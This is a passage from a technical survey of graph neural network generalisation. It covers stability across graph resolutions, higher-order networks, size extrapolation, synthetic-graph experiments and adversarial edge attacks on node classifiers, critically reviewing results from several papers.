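| $\omega = 1$ | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| $\omega = 10$ | 0.12 | 0.33 |
| $\omega = 100$ | 0.000000002 | 0.11 |
| Coarse graph | 0 | 0.67 |

The agreement at $\omega = 1$ is a coincidence. As the graph approaches the coarse graph, the output at node 3 moves away from the coarse output. In the limit, node 3 receives nothing from the other two nodes, as if it had no edges.

Koke and colleagues prove this for any graph whose edges are either ordinary or very heavy. As the ratio of ordinary to heavy weights shrinks, the GCN operator approaches one without the ordinary edges that touch a heavy cluster, with an error of the order of the square root of that ratio. Dividing the Laplacian by its largest eigenvalue, another common normalisation, removes all the ordinary edges. Attention loses the ordinary edges in the limit if it increases with edge weight, and the heavy edges if it decreases.

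For message passing in general, they argue that node 3's update does not involve $\omega$, so it cannot approach the coarse update as $\omega$ grows. This argument does not cover the case where the two updates agree from the start. For example, a plain weighted sum gives node 3 the value 2 in both graphs. But it fails at node 1, where it returns $\omega$, while the merged node in the coarse graph gets 0.

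None of this contradicts the positive theorems. The theorems for a fixed graph assume a small change in the graph operator, whereas the norm of $L_\omega$ grows without limit. Levie's theorem assumes edge weights of at most 1. Dividing all weights by $\omega$ would satisfy that assumption but give the edges to node 3 weight $1/\omega$, so in cut distance the rescaled triangles converge to a graph in which node 3 is isolated. A normalised-sum network is continuous along that sequence. The discontinuity appears only if we take the merged graph as the limit instead, which is reasonable for molecules.

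### A network that is continuous across resolutions

The repair is to pass features through a mixture of heat kernels,

$$\psi(L) = \int_0^\infty \hat\psi(t)\,e^{-tL}\,dt,$$

in place of the usual operator. The simplest choice is a single heat kernel. Another is $\hat\psi(t) = e^{-\lambda t}$, which gives the resolvent $(\lambda I + L)^{-1}$. If $F$ and $\underline F$ are the network's final vectors for the fine and the coarse graph, Koke and colleagues prove that

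$$\|F - \underline F\| \le C_\theta\,\max_i\int_0^\infty |\hat\psi_i(t)|\;\|e^{-tL_\omega} - J^\uparrow e^{-t\underline L}J^\downarrow\|\,dt,$$

where $i$ runs over the mixtures in the network and $C_\theta$ depends on the learned weights. For the triangle and the resolvent with $\lambda = 1$, the integral is $1/(2\omega+2)$, which falls from 0.25 at $\omega = 1$ to 0.005 at $\omega = 100$.

In the message-passing version, every node sends a message to every other node, weighted by the corresponding entry of $\psi(L)$. The entries decay exponentially with distance, so most are tiny and an implementation can drop them. The readout weights each node by its mass, so a merged node of mass 2 counts as two nodes.

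Unlike Levie's theorem, this one does not give a single constant that holds for graphs of all sizes. In the proof for the message-passing version, the constant grows with the total mass of the graph. The proof also assumes that the readout never magnifies differences, but a sum over $n$ nodes of mass 1 can magnify a root-sum-square difference by a factor of $\sqrt n$. Neither point affects convergence for a single molecule.

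The main experiment uses QM7, a set of 7,165 organic molecules with up to seven heavy (non-hydrogen) atoms. The task is to predict the energy needed to break a molecule into separate atoms, which ranges from 600 to 2,200 kcal/mol. An edge joins every pair of atoms, and its weight is the product of their charges divided by the distance between them. To make the coarse version, Koke and colleagues merged each hydrogen into the nearest heavy atom. The table gives the mean absolute error in kcal/mol for some of the networks. GIN is the sum-based network from the section on tree distances, and LanczosNet is a spectral network designed to combine several scales.

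| Network | Fine → fine | Fine → coarse | Coarse → coarse | Coarse → fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 63.6 | 136.7 | 63.6 | 138.1 |
| GIN | 17 | 658.4 | 38.3 | 1,835.4 |
| LanczosNet | 9.9 | 938.4 | 88.2 | 658.6 |
| Spectral, heat kernel | 15.9 | 15.9 | 16.0 | 16.0 |
| Message passing, resolvent | 18.0 | 18.0 | 17.6 | 17.6 |

Each arrow points from the training resolution to the testing resolution. GIN's error of 1,835 is about as large as the energies, while the repaired networks do equally well at both resolutions. The repaired networks also beat GCN by a wide margin, although LanczosNet is more accurate than they are when trained and tested on the fine graphs.

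Some of the consistency on QM7 may come from averaging. In ethane, the edge weights are so large that a heat kernel with $t = 1$ shrinks every difference between atoms to less than 1% of its original size. The output of a network built on that kernel would depend almost entirely on the molecule's composition, which is the same at both resolutions. A much smaller $t$ would preserve more of the structure.

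In citation networks, Koke and colleagues replaced each paper with a clique of $k$ nodes, as if its sections all cited one another. A node's degree grows with $k$, so GCN's weight on an edge between two cliques shrinks like $1/k$. The ordinary GNNs lost accuracy as $k$ grew, while the repaired ones kept most of theirs. Averaging over the whole graph cannot explain these results, because the task is to label individual papers.

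They also ran two tests on synthetic graphs. In a block model where every cluster is a clique, the repaired networks' final vectors differed from those for the coarse graph by 0.12 to 0.30, compared with 4.39 for GCN and about 24,900 for GIN. These distances are hard to compare across architectures because a sum-based network produces much larger vectors. In the other test, they placed a signal at one point of a mesh on a torus and measured the response at a second point. As the mesh became finer, the response of most standard networks fell to zero, because a fixed number of layers covers an ever smaller part of the surface. The response of the repaired networks stayed nearly the same.

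### Squaring the edge entries

Many higher-order networks, which work on pairs or larger groups of nodes, apply a nonlinearity directly to the entries of the adjacency matrix. Suppose a network squares every entry and returns the average. In a large coin-toss graph, the entries are 0 or 1, so squaring does not change them and the output is close to ½. The limit of these graphs is the constant graphon ½, for which the same network returns ¼.

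A coin-toss graph with 1,000 nodes is within about 0.032 of the constant graphon in cut distance. This distance tends to zero as the graphs grow, but the outputs still differ by ¼, so the network is discontinuous. The discontinuity requires only one squaring step and no large weights.

Herbst and Jegelka (2025), in *Higher-Order Graphon Neural Networks*, trace the discontinuity of higher-order networks in cut distance to patterns with repeated edges. The density of a single edge in a graphon $W$ is the integral of $W$, and the density of a doubled edge is the integral of $W^2$. When graphons converge in cut distance, the densities of all patterns without repeated edges converge too, but the densities of patterns with repeated edges may not. The higher-order versions of the Weisfeiler-Leman colouring for graphons also detect patterns with repeated edges, so networks with the same power to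 distinguish graphons are discontinuous.

The missing premise is linearity in the edge weights. In Levie's proof, a message-passing layer averages the edge weights against functions of the node features, and the random errors in individual edges cancel before any nonlinearity acts on the result. Squaring each edge weight first prevents that cancellation. Message passing cannot compute the density of triangles, yet that density is continuous in cut distance, so the extra power of higher-order networks does not by itself break continuity.

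These networks are continuous in a finer distance, the average absolute difference between entries after the best matching. But this distance has the same defect as counting edited edges, because a coin-toss graph is at distance ½ from the constant graphon at every size. Continuity in this distance therefore does not imply convergence for sampled graphs.

Herbst and Jegelka reply that transfer remains achievable even though the outputs don't converge to the output on the graphon. The squaring network is an example. Its outputs on coin-toss graphs with 1,000 and 10,000 nodes are both about ½ and typically differ by less than 0.001. Each entry in an unweighted graph's adjacency matrix equals its own square, so a doubled edge counts as a single edge, and the density of the simplified pattern converges. The usual proof of transfer fails here because it compares the output on each graph with the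 output on the graphon. But the outputs on large samples still converge to a common limit, which differs from the output on the graphon.

The discontinuity is a problem when training and test graphs represent edges differently. Suppose the training graphs contain estimated edge probabilities, all equal to ½, and the test graphs contain observed edges that occur with those probabilities. The squaring network returns ¼ on the training graphs and ½ on the test graphs, regardless of graph size. One remedy, which Cai and Wang proposed in 2022, is to estimate the edge probabilities before applying a restricted type of higher-order network. Herbst and Jegelka report that convergence then holds under certain regularity conditions.

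### Local patterns that the training graphs lack

A continuous network can also fail on larger graphs because training did not determine its behaviour there. *From Local Structures to Size Generalization in Graph Neural Networks* (Yehudai, Fetaya and colleagues, 2021) describes what a network can learn from its training graphs in terms of $d$-patterns. A node's $d$-pattern is the colour that the Weisfeiler-Leman algorithm gives it after $d$ rounds. If all nodes have the same features, the 1-pattern is the node's degree, and the 2-pattern also includes how many of its neighbours have each degree.

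A network with $d$ layers gives the same output to all nodes with the same $d$-pattern. Yehudai and colleagues show that, conversely, for any finite list of $d$-patterns and any target values, some sum-based network with $d+2$ layers returns exactly those values. For $P$ patterns, $c$ possible features and a maximum degree of $N$, a width of $\max\{(N+1)^d c,\ 2\sqrt P\}$ is enough. With $N = 4$, $c = 10$ and $d = 3$, which might suit molecules, the first term is 1,250. For a social network with degrees up to 100 and the same $c$ and $d$, it exceeds ten million.

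The theorem on failure follows from this freedom. Suppose some network with $d$ layers solves a graph-level regression task on graphs of every size, and every test graph contains at least one node whose $d$-pattern never occurs in training. Then some network with at most $d+3$ layers has zero error on the training graphs and an arbitrarily large error on every test graph. In the proof, the network assigns correct values to the patterns that occur in training and wrong values to the rest, and the readout carries the wrong values into the prediction for the whole graph.

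Counting edges is a simple case. The sum of the degrees is twice the number of edges, so a network can compute each node's degree $k$, add up the results and halve the total. If no training graph has a degree above 3, the node function

$$k + 100\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(k-3)$$

fits the training data just as well, because the second term is zero whenever $k \le 3$. On a star with four outer nodes, it gives 108/2 = 54 edges instead of 4.

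For node-level tasks, the possible error depends on the share of test nodes with unfamiliar patterns. If a set of patterns never occurs in training but covers 30% of the test nodes, some network with $d+2$ layers is almost perfect in training but wrong on at least those 30%. Patterns that are very rare in training have nearly the same effect.

Stability does not prevent this failure. A penalty on the Lipschitz constant would discourage the function above, whose slope jumps from 1 to 101. But $\min(k, 3)$ also fits the training data, and it never changes faster than $k$, the correct function. On a star with 1,000 outer nodes, it gives 501.5 edges instead of 1,000. Any limit on the Lipschitz constant that allows the correct network also allows this one.

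The bound on target error still holds for both networks, but it is large because a node with 1,000 neighbours is far from every training node under a distance that suits sum aggregation. The missing premise is that the test graphs lie close to the training graphs. Stability limits how far the output can move over that distance, but it does not determine the direction in which the correct answer moves. Herbst and Jegelka call this setting extrapolation, to distinguish it from transfer between graphs of similar structure.

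Changing the aggregation sometimes brings the test graphs closer to the training graphs. Yehudai and colleagues compare random graphs of $n$ and $2n$ nodes with the same fixed edge probability. For $n = 1{,}000$ and probability ½, degrees are near 500 in the small graphs and near 1,000 in the large ones, so the two sizes almost never share a 1-pattern. A sum-based network can therefore be right on one size and wrong on the other. A normalised-sum network receives a value near ½ at nearly every node of both graphs. Its outputs for 0.501 and 0.5015 can differ greatly only if its Lipschitz constant is very large, so here a limit on the constant does rule out solutions that work on one size and fail on the other.

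The theorem guarantees that bad weights exist but doesn't show that training finds them. For edge counting with one layer, Yehudai and colleagues also prove that training on graphs with too little variety leads to a wrong solution with probability 1 over the random starting weights. For example, if every training graph is a ring, each graph has as many edges as nodes, so the network can fit the data by counting edges, counting nodes or using a suitable mixture of the two. Training from random starting weights almost never leads to the pure edge count.

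Regularisation does not in general select the correct solution either. If all features are 1, a linear layer with separate weights for the node itself ($w_2$), its neighbours ($w_1$) and a constant ($b$) returns $(w_2 + b)\,n + 2w_1|E|$ after summation over the $n$ nodes, where $|E|$ is the number of edges. On rings, every choice with $w_2 + b + 2w_1 = 1$ gives the exact number of edges. The choice with the smallest sum of squares is $w_2 = b = 1/6$ and $w_1 = 1/3$, which predicts 33.3 edges instead of 45 on a complete graph with ten nodes.

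For deeper networks, only experiments can show how often training ends at such solutions. The theorem identifies graph families in which the risk grows with graph size, such as preferential attachment graphs, where new nodes are more likely to connect to well-connected ones and the largest degree therefore keeps increasing. Molecules have a fixed limit on degree, but a larger molecule can still contain 2-patterns or 3-patterns that were absent from the training graphs.

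### Repeated copies of one graph

An averaged readout cannot distinguish a graph from two separate copies of it, because the second copy repeats the same node values and leaves their average unchanged. This is harmless for many tasks, such as predicting the average degree, but *On Sparse Graph Limits for Neural Combinatorial Optimization* (Le and Weber, 2026) gives a counterexample from graph partitioning. The task is to split the nodes into two groups so as to minimise the number of edges between the groups divided by $n$, plus the distance of the first group's share of the nodes from ½.

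For a complete graph on four nodes, the objective reaches its minimum of ½ when all nodes are in one group. An even split cuts four edges and gives a value of 1. For two copies of this graph, putting each copy in its own group gives 0. If all nodes have the same feature, a message-passing network with an averaged readout gives the same output for both inputs, so its estimate of the minimum is wrong by at least ¼ on one of them.

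Random initial features can break some of these symmetries. Each node starts with an independent random number, and the network can detect a short cycle when the same number returns to a node by a second route. Le and Weber prove that, for some tasks, random features work only if the network is deep enough. Their example is computing the smallest number of edges per node that must be deleted to make a graph 2-colourable, meaning that its nodes can be coloured with two colours so that no remaining edge joins two nodes of the same colour.

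The proof starts from a graph $X$ with $K$ nodes, all of degree $D$, and no short cycles. Its double cover $B$ contains two copies of each node $u$, called $u_0$ and $u_1$. $B$ has the edges $u_0$–$v_1$ and $u_1$–$v_0$ for every edge $u$–$v$ of $X$. For example, the double cover of a triangle is a hexagon. A double cover is always 2-colourable, because every edge joins a copy labelled 0 to a copy labelled 1. The network has to distinguish $m$ copies of $B$ from $2m$ copies of $X$, which have the same number of nodes and the same degrees.

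1. *The correct answers differ.* Le and Weber choose $X$ from a family of Ramanujan graphs, which are sparse but very well connected. If a colouring assigns $x_u = 1$ or $-1$ to each node, the number of edges with equal colours at both ends, divided by $K$, is $(D + x^\top Ax/K)/4$. The smallest eigenvalue of $A$ is at least $-2\sqrt{D-1}$, so the correct answer for the copies of $X$ is at least
$$c_0 = \frac{D - 2\sqrt{D-1}}{4}.$$
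For $D = 6$ this is 0.38 edges per node, or about 13% of all edges. For the copies of $B$, the correct answer is 0.

2. *The neighbourhoods agree.* If the shortest cycle in $X$ has more than $2t+1$ edges, everything within $t$ steps of any node is the same tree in both graphs. After $t$ layers, the random node values therefore have the same distribution in both.

3. *Averaging removes the remaining differences.* Values at nodes more than $2t$ steps apart are independent. If all values are bounded, the variance of their average falls like $1/m$, so both averages approach the same vector as the number of copies grows. A readout with a fixed Lipschitz constant then returns nearly the same prediction for both graphs.

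The network must therefore have an error of nearly $c_0/2$ or more on one of the two graphs when $m$ is large. The length of the shortest cycle in these Ramanujan graphs grows like $\log K$, so a network needs at least $c_1\log K$ layers, for some constant $c_1 > 0$, to keep its expected error below a fixed level under $c_0/2$ for every number of copies. This bound grows slowly, only doubling when the component size goes from 1,000 nodes to a million, but it means that no network of fixed depth works for all component sizes.

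Odd rings would not be enough for this proof. A shallow network cannot distinguish a long odd ring from an even one, but deleting one edge makes the odd ring 2-colourable. The correct answer is therefore only $1/K$, and the error becomes negligible as the ring grows. In the Ramanujan graphs, the odd cycles are also long, but the correct answer stays above $c_0$.

The network in this theorem is stable, and it fails partly because it is stable. The missing premise is that the labelling rule is Lipschitz in the distance that describes which graphs the network can distinguish. That premise fails here because the two graphs are at distance zero when compared by their neighbourhood trees up to depth $t$, while their correct answers differ by at least $c_0$.

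The theorem covers only local networks with bounded node values and an averaged readout of fixed Lipschitz constant. It does not cover global attention, positional identifiers, sum pooling or bounds that grow with the graph. Le and Weber prove that, on graphs of bounded degree and treewidth (a measure of how far a graph is from being a tree), a message-passing network with fixed weights, random initial features and an averaged readout can approximate the cost of the best colouring at every graph size with high probability. The network's depth does not depend on the number of nodes. Like the theorem of Yehudai and colleagues, this result shows that suitable weights exist, but whether training can find them remains open.

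## Experiments on synthetic graphs

A network can fit its training graphs perfectly and still fail on graphs with unfamiliar local patterns, but the theorem that proves this does not establish how often training produces such a network. Researchers can check this on synthetic graphs. They choose the random model that generates the graphs, so they know exactly how the training and test graphs differ and what the correct answer is at every size.

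### Size and degree

Yehudai and colleagues ran such tests alongside their theorem in 2021. They gave a "teacher" network random weights and trained a "student" network to reproduce its outputs. Because the two networks were of the same type, some setting of the student's weights is correct for graphs of every size. The training graphs had 40 to 50 nodes, and an edge joined each pair with probability 0.3, so a node had about 13 neighbours on average.

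The student's loss was close to zero on small graphs held out from training, but it rose when the test graphs grew to 150 nodes at the same edge probability. A node in the largest graphs has about 45 neighbours, far more than in training. When Yehudai and colleagues lowered the edge probability to keep the average degree constant, the student did much better on large graphs. They also fixed the test size at 100 nodes and varied only the edge probability. The loss was lowest at 0.15, where the average degree is close to that of the training graphs.

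The table gives test losses on 100-node graphs for two kinds of sum-based network.

| Task | Basic network, probability 0.3 | Basic network, 0.15 | GIN, 0.3 | GIN, 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degree of each node | 348 | 0.0012 | 73 | 0.33 |
| Number of edges | 1,800,000 | 5.1 | 420,000 | 6.7 |
| Teacher's output for the graph | 18,000 | 0.04 | 5,487 | 0.04 |

At probability 0.3, the spread in loss between runs is larger than the average loss in every case, so a few very bad runs probably dominate the average. The absolute losses are also hard to interpret, because the paper describes them as squared errors in one place and as mean differences in another. But matching the degree lowers the loss by a factor of more than 200 in every row.

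Adding layers makes the problem worse. On a task of predicting the size of the largest clique, going from one layer to three raised the basic network's loss from 402 to 2,325 when the degrees differed, but only from 96 to 119 when they matched. This fits the theory, because a deeper network distinguishes more patterns and so is exposed to more unfamiliar ones.

Graph neural networks can generalise poorly to larger graphs even when the average degree matches that of the training graphs. In preferential attachment graphs where each new node adds four edges, the average degree stays near 8, but the largest degree grows with the number of nodes. Networks with two or three layers learned to count edges on such graphs with 10 to 50 nodes, but their errors grew as the test graphs approached 500 nodes.

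*Going with the Flow* (2025) tests graph neural networks that estimate how much influence each player has in a cooperative game, varying the edge probability while keeping the number of nodes fixed. The error is lowest when the training and test probabilities match, and a mismatch raises it more at 100 nodes than at 20. Average degree could explain this too, since changing the probability by 0.1 changes the average degree by about 2 at 20 nodes and by about 10 at 100.

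### A size test that also changes the degree

Max-Cut is the problem of dividing the nodes of a graph into two groups so that the edges between the groups have the largest possible total weight. Exact solvers need upper bounds on the best cut, and they often get them from a relaxation, an easier problem that replaces each node's group label (1 or −1) with a unit vector. *Solving Max-Cut to Global Optimality via Feasibility-Preserving Graph Neural Networks* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2026) trained GNNs to predict these bounds on random graphs with 100 nodes and edge probability 0.1, then tested the networks on larger graphs with the same edge probability. The gap in the table is the relative difference between the predicted bound and the optimum of the relaxation, not between the predicted bound and the best cut.

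| Nodes | Average degree | Gap, sums over all nodes | Gap, sums over edges only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.9 | 0.60% | 0.63% |
| 150 | 14.9 | 2.55% | 3.20% |
| 200 | 19.9 | 4.09% | 4.71% |

Chen and colleagues present this as a test of size, but the average degree doubles along with the number of nodes. Holding it at 9.9 would require an edge probability of 0.066 at 150 nodes and 0.050 at 200. Even then, size would still affect the first network, which computes a feature for every pair of nodes by summing over all $n$ nodes, so its sums grow with $n$ at any degree. The second network sums only over edges, and its gap grows by a similar factor. For both networks, a wider gap slows the solver but doesn't make its answer wrong, because a correction step turns every prediction into a valid bound.

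The choice of normalisation also affects generalisation to larger graphs. Chen and colleagues trained networks on graphs with edge probability 0.5 and up to 100 nodes, then tested them on graphs with 180 nodes. The network with layer normalisation, which rescales each feature vector separately, failed to generalise, while the alternatives kept the gap reasonably small. They say that only the size differs between the training and test graphs, but the average degree also rises from about 50 to about 90. *The Structure Gap* (2026) acknowledges the same problem in its own size test, where networks trained on 8-node graphs must decide whether a path connects two nodes in 24-node graphs.

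A network can remain accurate when the average degree changes. In *Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?*, a network learns two or three steps of the Bellman–Ford algorithm for shortest paths. At a fixed edge probability of 0.1, its error is 0.0034 on graphs with 64 nodes and 0.0038 on graphs with 1,024, although the average degree rises from about 6 to about 102. The errors are nearly the same when the degree is held fixed. Three choices favour the correct solution: the layers match the steps of the algorithm, the training set includes graphs designed to determine the weights, and a penalty favours sparse weights. Replacing this penalty with an ordinary one on squared weights raises the error on a more varied set of 1,024-node graphs from 0.003 to about 0.037, and the error then differs greatly between runs.

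### Training on larger graphs

Zhu and colleagues split the change in output into two sampling errors and a mismatch between graphons, and they designed their experiments around this split. They use eight graphons, each equal to 0.5 plus eight terms built from sine and cosine waves, and the task is to identify which one generated a graph. The graphs are dense and have no node features. Every edge carries its exact weight $W(x,y)$, so only the node positions are random.

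Each class has a training budget of 100,000 nodes. A mixing parameter sets the share of this budget for graphs with 512 and 1,024 nodes instead of 128 and 256. The test set has 40 graphs at each of these four sizes and 40 at 2,048 nodes, a size not used in training. The main network, DeepSets, averages a learned function of the nodes' positional encodings and does not use the edges directly. By default, the encodings are 32 eigenvectors.

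As the share of large graphs rises, the measured discrepancy between training and test encodings falls steadily, and the training error stays near zero. The test error, however, is U-shaped. Zhu and colleagues explain this by splitting it into the sizes seen in training and the unseen size. The error at 2,048 nodes soon drops to almost zero, while the error on the seen sizes climbs and eventually dominates. Their explanation is coverage: a budget spent on large graphs leaves too few small ones to learn from. GIN, which does use the edges, shows the same pattern. (One figure caption assigns the trends the other way round, but the text and the GIN results agree with each other.)

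"Seen" is not strictly accurate at the ends of the range. When the whole budget goes to large graphs, the training set contains no graphs of 128 or 256 nodes, so two of the four "seen" sizes are unseen. The number of graphs, calculated from the budget, also changes.

| Share of nodes in large graphs | Graphs with 128 or 256 nodes, per class | Graphs with 512 or 1,024 nodes, per class |
|---|---|---|
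| 0% | 520 | 0 |
| 20% | 416 | 26 |
| 100% | 0 | 130 |

Moving the budget to large graphs therefore cuts the number of training examples by a factor of four. The low error at 2,048 nodes suggests that having fewer examples is not the main cause of the rise in error, but small graphs are noisier and may need more examples. Separating the effect of graph size from that of the number of examples would require an experiment with a fixed number of graphs.

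The graph size not seen in training is also the easiest one. Sampling error shrinks roughly like $1/\sqrt n$, so a graph with 2,048 nodes is about four times closer to its graphon than a graph with 128. Larger training graphs reduce one of the two sampling errors in the decomposition, but they don't reduce the error from sampling a small test graph. The results for each size therefore agree with the theory, even though the total test error seems not to.

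The test error rises even though the discrepancy falls. This is possible because the discrepancy compares the encodings of all training nodes, pooled together, with those of all test nodes, so it may not reflect differences between individual graphs. Suppose one training graph has the encoding 0 at every node and another has 1 at every node, while each test graph has 0 at half its nodes and 1 at the other half. The pooled distributions are identical, so the discrepancy is zero, but no test graph resembles any training graph. The Wasserstein distance in the bound on target error compares whole graphs, so it would be greater than zero here.

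### Changing the generator

For their generator-shift test, Zhu and colleagues took the network trained with 20% of the budget on large graphs, whose test error was below 0.05. Without retraining it, they replaced half of the test graphs with graphs from perturbed versions of the graphons. The error on these graphs rose sharply as soon as the graphons were perturbed at all, while the error on the unperturbed graphs barely changed.

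Zhu and colleagues conclude that generator shift alone is not necessarily hard at familiar sizes, and that combining it with an unfamiliar size causes the severe errors. The reported results do not support this. The network is fixed and the unperturbed graphs come from the original graphons, so the error on them does not depend on how harmful the perturbation is. Testing the conclusion requires comparing perturbed graphs of familiar and unfamiliar size, but they do not report the error on perturbed graphs by size.

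The sizes in the test set give a partial check. If the perturbed half has the same mix of sizes as the whole set, only a fifth of its graphs have 2,048 nodes, so an error above 0.2 on that half would have to include mistakes at familiar sizes. As it stands, the experiment shows that this network is sensitive to changes in the generator, but it doesn't show that familiar sizes protect the network from them.

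### The number of eigenvectors

To test their stability bound for positional encodings, Zhu and colleagues retrained the network for different numbers of eigenvectors $k$, with five runs for each. Small values gave a high error because the encodings contained too little information. The error was lowest at intermediate values and rose again at larger ones, most of all on graphs with 2,048 nodes. GIN behaved similarly up to $k = 64$. Beyond that, many runs trained poorly and some fell to near-chance accuracy, so Zhu and colleagues left them out.

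This pattern is consistent with the bound but does not show that small eigenvalue gaps are the cause. Zhu and colleagues compare the error with the constant from the bound, $\sqrt k$ divided by the smallest gap. That constant always increases with $k$, because adding an eigenvector can never widen the smallest gap, so it would rise alongside any decline at large $k$. Another possible cause is that the later eigenvectors are mostly noise. Each graphon is a sum of at most nine patterns and has at most nine non-zero eigenvalues. Any further eigenvectors belong to the eigenvalue 0, which has infinitely many, so the gap is zero and the stability theorem no longer applies. The default of 32 eigenvectors is well past this point. A better test would vary the gap while keeping $k$ fixed.

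The projection-based encoding should do better when eigenvalues are close together within a well-separated group, but in the experiment it also got worse as $k$ grew. Zhu and colleagues point out that their version learns part of the encoding during training, and that their graphons have no such group once $k$ exceeds the graphons' rank. The predicted advantage therefore remains untested.

### Adding larger artificial graphs

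If large graphs are closer to their graphon, adding some to the training set might help. Zhu and colleagues call this graph merging. They estimate a graphon for each class from its training graphs, sample new graphs from it that are twice as large on average, and add 1% of these to the training set. On the synthetic task, this lowered the error when the budget went entirely to small graphs or entirely to large ones, and made little difference in between.

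Coverage explains the first gain, since the added graphs have the large sizes that were missing, but not the second, where the missing graphs are small and the added ones have about 1,500 nodes. The second gain was measured with only about ten added graphs and a test set of 200, so it may be noise.

They also tested merging on three real data sets. COLLAB contains collaboration networks of researchers, IMDB-BINARY networks of actors who appeared in the same films, and REDDIT-BINARY networks of users who replied to one another. The table gives the test error, in per cent, for different amounts of added graphs.

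| Data set | None added | 1% added | 2% added | 3% added | 4% added | 5% added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLLAB | 43.84 | 40.69 | 44.28 | 42.56 | 43.55 | 47.53 |
| IMDB-BINARY | 46.31 | 46.31 | 46.31 | 45.08 | 53.69 | 46.31 |
| REDDIT-BINARY | 41.08 | 43.67 | 42.93 | 40.84 | 41.82 | 43.30 |

Merging raised the error in seven of the fifteen cases, including four of the five on REDDIT-BINARY, where the exception was the 3% ratio. It lowered the error in five cases and left it unchanged in three. The best ratio lowered the error by 3.2 percentage points on COLLAB, 1.2 on IMDB-BINARY and 0.2 on REDDIT-BINARY. Choosing the best of five ratios by test error would tend to produce small gains like the last two even if merging had no effect.

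The IMDB-BINARY results suggest that the network learned very little. Four of the six errors are exactly 46.31%, and the error with 4% added is 53.69%. These two numbers add up to 100%, as they would if the network gave every graph the same label and switched to the other label in that one case.

### From synthetic to real graphs

Synthetic tests can separate causes that are mixed together in real data. *When do neural ordinary differential equations generalize on complex networks?* (2026), for example, varies the number of nodes from 64 to 8,192 and separately changes how unequal the degrees are and how strongly neighbours cluster. On the small graphs, the results depend on which process the neural network models, but graphs with very unequal degrees and strong clustering appear to be the hardest.

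Zhu and colleagues get this control by leaving out much of what real graphs contain. Their graphs have no node features or missing edges, and the generator always determines the label. *GraphUniverse* (Van Langendonck, Miolane and colleagues, 2025) uses a richer random model, in which communities keep their typical features and connections from one graph to the next. It trains networks on graphs with 50 to 200 nodes and tests them on graphs with up to 700, keeping the same target range for the average degree. Accuracy at identifying each node's community fell by only about 2%, which fits the earlier finding that size matters less when the degrees match.

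When counting triangles, by contrast, GIN did well at the training sizes but failed on the larger graphs, even with the average degree controlled. This is probably because message passing cannot count triangles directly, so GIN has to infer their number from other properties of the graph, and the relationship between those properties and the number of triangles can change with size. In a large random graph with average degree $d$, the expected number of triangles is about $d^3/6$ however many nodes there are, so a network that infers the count from the number of nodes will be wrong on larger graphs.

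The effect of a shift depends on its direction as well as its size. Van Langendonck and colleagues found that the same increase in homophily, the tendency of connected nodes to share a label, could lower a network's accuracy if the training graphs had low homophily but raise it if they had medium homophily. A distance-based bound penalises shifts of the same size equally, whether they make the task harder or easier.

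They also checked whether synthetic results carry over to real data. For five real data sets, they generated synthetic graphs with similar structural properties and compared how nine architectures ranked on the real and synthetic graphs. The rankings correlated positively in all five cases, even after excluding the two architectures that do not use message passing, which did badly everywhere. But the synthetic task was always to identify communities, whatever the original task was, and the comparison involved no deliberate shift. The results support using synthetic graphs to choose between architectures, but not to predict how much accuracy a network will lose on a new kind of real graph.

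## Experiments with deliberately chosen edge changes

A random edit seldom changes the edge that matters most to a prediction, but an adversary can search for that edge. For example, a fraudster who controls a few accounts can choose which links to create. Researchers simulate such attacks by letting a search algorithm change a limited number of edges and counting how many predictions it can make wrong. Stability bounds cover every edit of a given size, including the most harmful one, and these experiments show how much more harmful that edit can be than an average one.

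### The first demonstrations

Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018) ran the first study of this kind on graphs with node features, *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*. They used two citation networks and a network of political blogs, and attacked 40 correctly classified nodes one at a time. The maximum number of changes for each node was its number of neighbours plus two, and each change could add an edge, delete one or alter a feature. They then retrained the classifier on the edited graph. The table gives the share of target nodes that a GCN classified correctly.

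| Data set | Nodes | Edges | No changes | Random new edges | Chosen changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 2,810 | 7,981 | 90% | 61% | 1% |
| Citeseer | 2,110 | 3,757 | 88% | 60% | 2% |
| Political blogs | 1,222 | 16,714 | 93% | 36% | 6% |

The random edges were restricted to ones joining the target to a node of another class, but they still did much less harm than the deliberately chosen changes.

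The budget is small relative to the whole graph but large relative to one node's neighbourhood. For a node with three neighbours, the budget is five edge changes, which is 0.06% of the edges in Cora-ML but enough to remove the edges to all three neighbours and add edges to two other nodes. Zügner and colleagues also required the degree distribution of the whole graph to stay statistically similar, but this does not prevent large changes to a single node's neighbourhood.

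Because the budget grows with degree, accuracy fell from 100% to 5% even on nodes with more than 100 neighbours. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (Ngo, Alom and colleagues, 2026) instead allowed between one and five edits per node, whatever its degree. It compared seven attacks on six data sets in more than 453,000 experiments. On the citation networks, undefended GNNs misclassified only 5% to 28% of the highest-degree targets, depending on the attack, but a much larger share of the low-degree ones.

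On Cora, adding or deleting a single edge made a GCN misclassify 26% to 32% of the targeted nodes under the six optimised attacks, and 13% under a simple rule based on degrees and features. These figures don't estimate the risk for an average node, because Ngo and colleagues chose to include nodes with very high or very low degrees, and nodes that the network classified with very high or very low confidence.

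### Defences that had not faced an adapted attack

Many researchers responded with defences, and most reported good results. Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, sorted 49 of these defences by approach and selected seven before running any experiments. Researchers had usually tested a defence by computing harmful edits for a plain GCN and applying them to the defended network. Such edits tend to share a feature, such as joining papers with dissimilar vocabulary, and several defences filter out edges with that feature. An adaptive attack takes the defence into account and searches for harmful edges that the filter lets through.

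Mujkanovic and colleagues measured robustness by how far a network's accuracy stays above that of a network that ignores the edges, over a range of attack budgets. Adaptive attacks lowered this measure by 40% on average. Almost half of the defences did worse than an undefended GCN. One of these, which replaces the adjacency matrix with a simpler approximation, fell below 24% accuracy on Cora-ML when the attack changed 2% of the edges. Poor settings cannot explain these results, because the researchers had first tuned each defence to be as robust as possible without losing accuracy on the original graph.

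An attack gives only an upper bound on a network's robustness, and a better attack may lower that bound. In *EvA*, Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2025) found edits that did more harm than those of the best earlier method. They trained on part of Cora-ML and attacked separate test nodes, limiting the number of edge changes to a percentage of the edges at those nodes.

| Edges changed | GCN accuracy, earlier attack | GCN accuracy, new attack |
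|---|---|---|
| 2% | 73.2% | 69.0% |
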